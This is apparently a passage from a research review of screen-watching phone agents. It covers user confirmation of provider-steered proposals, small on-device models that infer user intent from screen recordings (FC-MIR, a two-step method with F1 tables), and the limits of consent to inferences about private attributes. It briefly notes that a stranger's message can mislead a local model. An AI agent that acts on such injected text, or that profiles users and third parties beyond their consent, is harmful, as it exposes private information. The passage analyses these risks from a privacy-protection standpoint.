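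Asking users to confirm before the agent acts protects them against clearly wrong offers. Wang and colleagues altered 43 proposals so that the option no longer matched the user's needs, then showed them again to simulated users, who rejected them all. The users accepted 91% of the proposals whose option did match their needs, even though the provider had chosen it. A user can judge whether a restaurant is suitable but cannot easily see why the agent picked it over two others.

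People may resist more when a proposal requires something of them. In 25 longer conversations about matters such as unpaid responsibilities and recurring commitments, steering raised the number of full approvals from two to six, so the simulated user still withheld full approval in 19. Asking the user to confirm is therefore worthwhile, especially before a payment. The confirmation request would be more informative if it also showed where the goal came from, for example that the request for a deposit came from someone outside the user's contacts.

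### Inference on the device

A provider cannot misuse screenshots that never leave the phone, but phones can run only fairly small models. Two studies tested whether such models can infer what a user is doing.

FC-MIR, the screen-recording system that Yang and colleagues developed at vivo, reduces how much the model has to process. Dropping blurred and repeated frames left 57% of the input, and joining the overlapping screens that scrolling produces reduced it to 44%. On 20 recordings of real use, a model with two billion parameters wrote summaries that scored 0.76 for similarity to the true intent with either reduced input and 0.77 with the full recording. In a separate test, training the small model on 200 examples raised its similarity from 0.825 to 0.862 on 60 recordings from other apps.

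Keeping only the last frame would reduce the input to 5% and expose much less, but similarity fell to 0.70. Suggestions for next operations also became less useful, scoring 16 out of 40 with the last frame, compared with 30 with the sequence. The earlier screens that make suggestions useful could also be used to profile the user. Yang and colleagues compare processing speeds at different image sizes but give no timings from a phone.

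*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) infers the user's intent in two steps. A small model first summarises each screen and what the user did there, using the neighbouring screens as context. A second, fine-tuned model reads only these summaries and writes the user's intent. The first model puts any guesses about the user's purpose in a separate field, which the system discards because speculation misled the second step.

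The researchers divided each intent into facts, such as the destination and date of a flight, and calculated F1 over those facts.

| Model | Method | Websites | Android apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | One step | 0.659 | 0.594 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | Two steps | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B | Two steps | 0.623 | 0.608 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large model | One step | 0.730 | 0.634 |

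When run in two steps, the small Gemini model roughly matched the large one. Its lead on websites is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between repeated scorings, which is 0.016. The two-step method costs about $600 per million recordings, two to three times as much as running the small model in one step. A faster version costs about $407 and should return the user's intent 0.24 seconds after their last action.

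Cohen and colleagues estimated these figures from prices and speeds for models in data centres, so the figures don't measure how quickly a phone could do the work or how much battery it would use. Their small models have seven or eight billion parameters, while Yang and colleagues consider even 4.4 billion too many for stable use on high-end phones.

In both studies, the small models described the task in the recording and did not predict a future goal. FC-MIR does suggest next steps, and experts rated its search suggestions 0.80 for usefulness, much higher than the operations it suggested. But those suggestions came from Doubao, a large model. LongNAP, which is also built on a small model, does predict future actions, but its predictions were usually wrong.

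Keeping data on the device does not make it safe, as the first version of Recall showed. A stranger's message can still mislead a local model. If the phone sends a predicted intent to a larger cloud model to carry out, the provider learns the goal and sees any screens the task requires.

### Consent to inferences not yet made

People who turn on a screen-watching agent can understand that it will see their screen, but not what it will infer about them. Cen and colleagues showed 16 people recordings of fictional users and asked how likely each kind of private information was to leak. Where participants thought a leak unlikely or were unsure, the models had inferred the correct attribute in 32% of cases. This figure includes cases where participants were unsure, so it overstates how often they were confidently wrong. But participants had just seen the same screens, so they had more to go on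 than most users, who would decide before the agent had recorded anything.

A recording can also reveal more when it is analyzed again later. When Cen and colleagues had each model build a profile five times from the same screenshots, keeping its earlier answers, the weakest model's success rate rose from 34% to 52%, and GPT-5-mini's rose by eight points. A better model could extract still more, so users who agree to indefinite storage are also accepting inferences by future models.

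One reply is that people often give open-ended consent. A patient, for example, lets a doctor examine them without knowing what the doctor will find. That consent is meaningful because the purpose is limited, the doctor has a duty of confidentiality, and the patient can ask about the results. An agent's developer could offer similar protections by restricting how inferences are used, ruling out subjects such as health, deleting screenshots quickly and, as GUMBO does, letting users read each conclusion.

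Such controls make consent an ongoing process, which works only if people keep paying attention. Two of GUMBO's users sometimes forgot it was running. A user can meaningfully agree in advance to a purpose, a storage period and a list of forbidden subjects, but can accept or reject a particular inference only after the agent has made it.

The friend in the restaurant chat has none of these choices. The user cannot consent on the friend's behalf, and the friend cannot see or delete what the agent concludes. Processing the messages on the device and deleting them quickly reduce the friend's exposure. If the friend objected to any processing, the agent would have to leave out the friend's messages and would probably miss the dinner plan.
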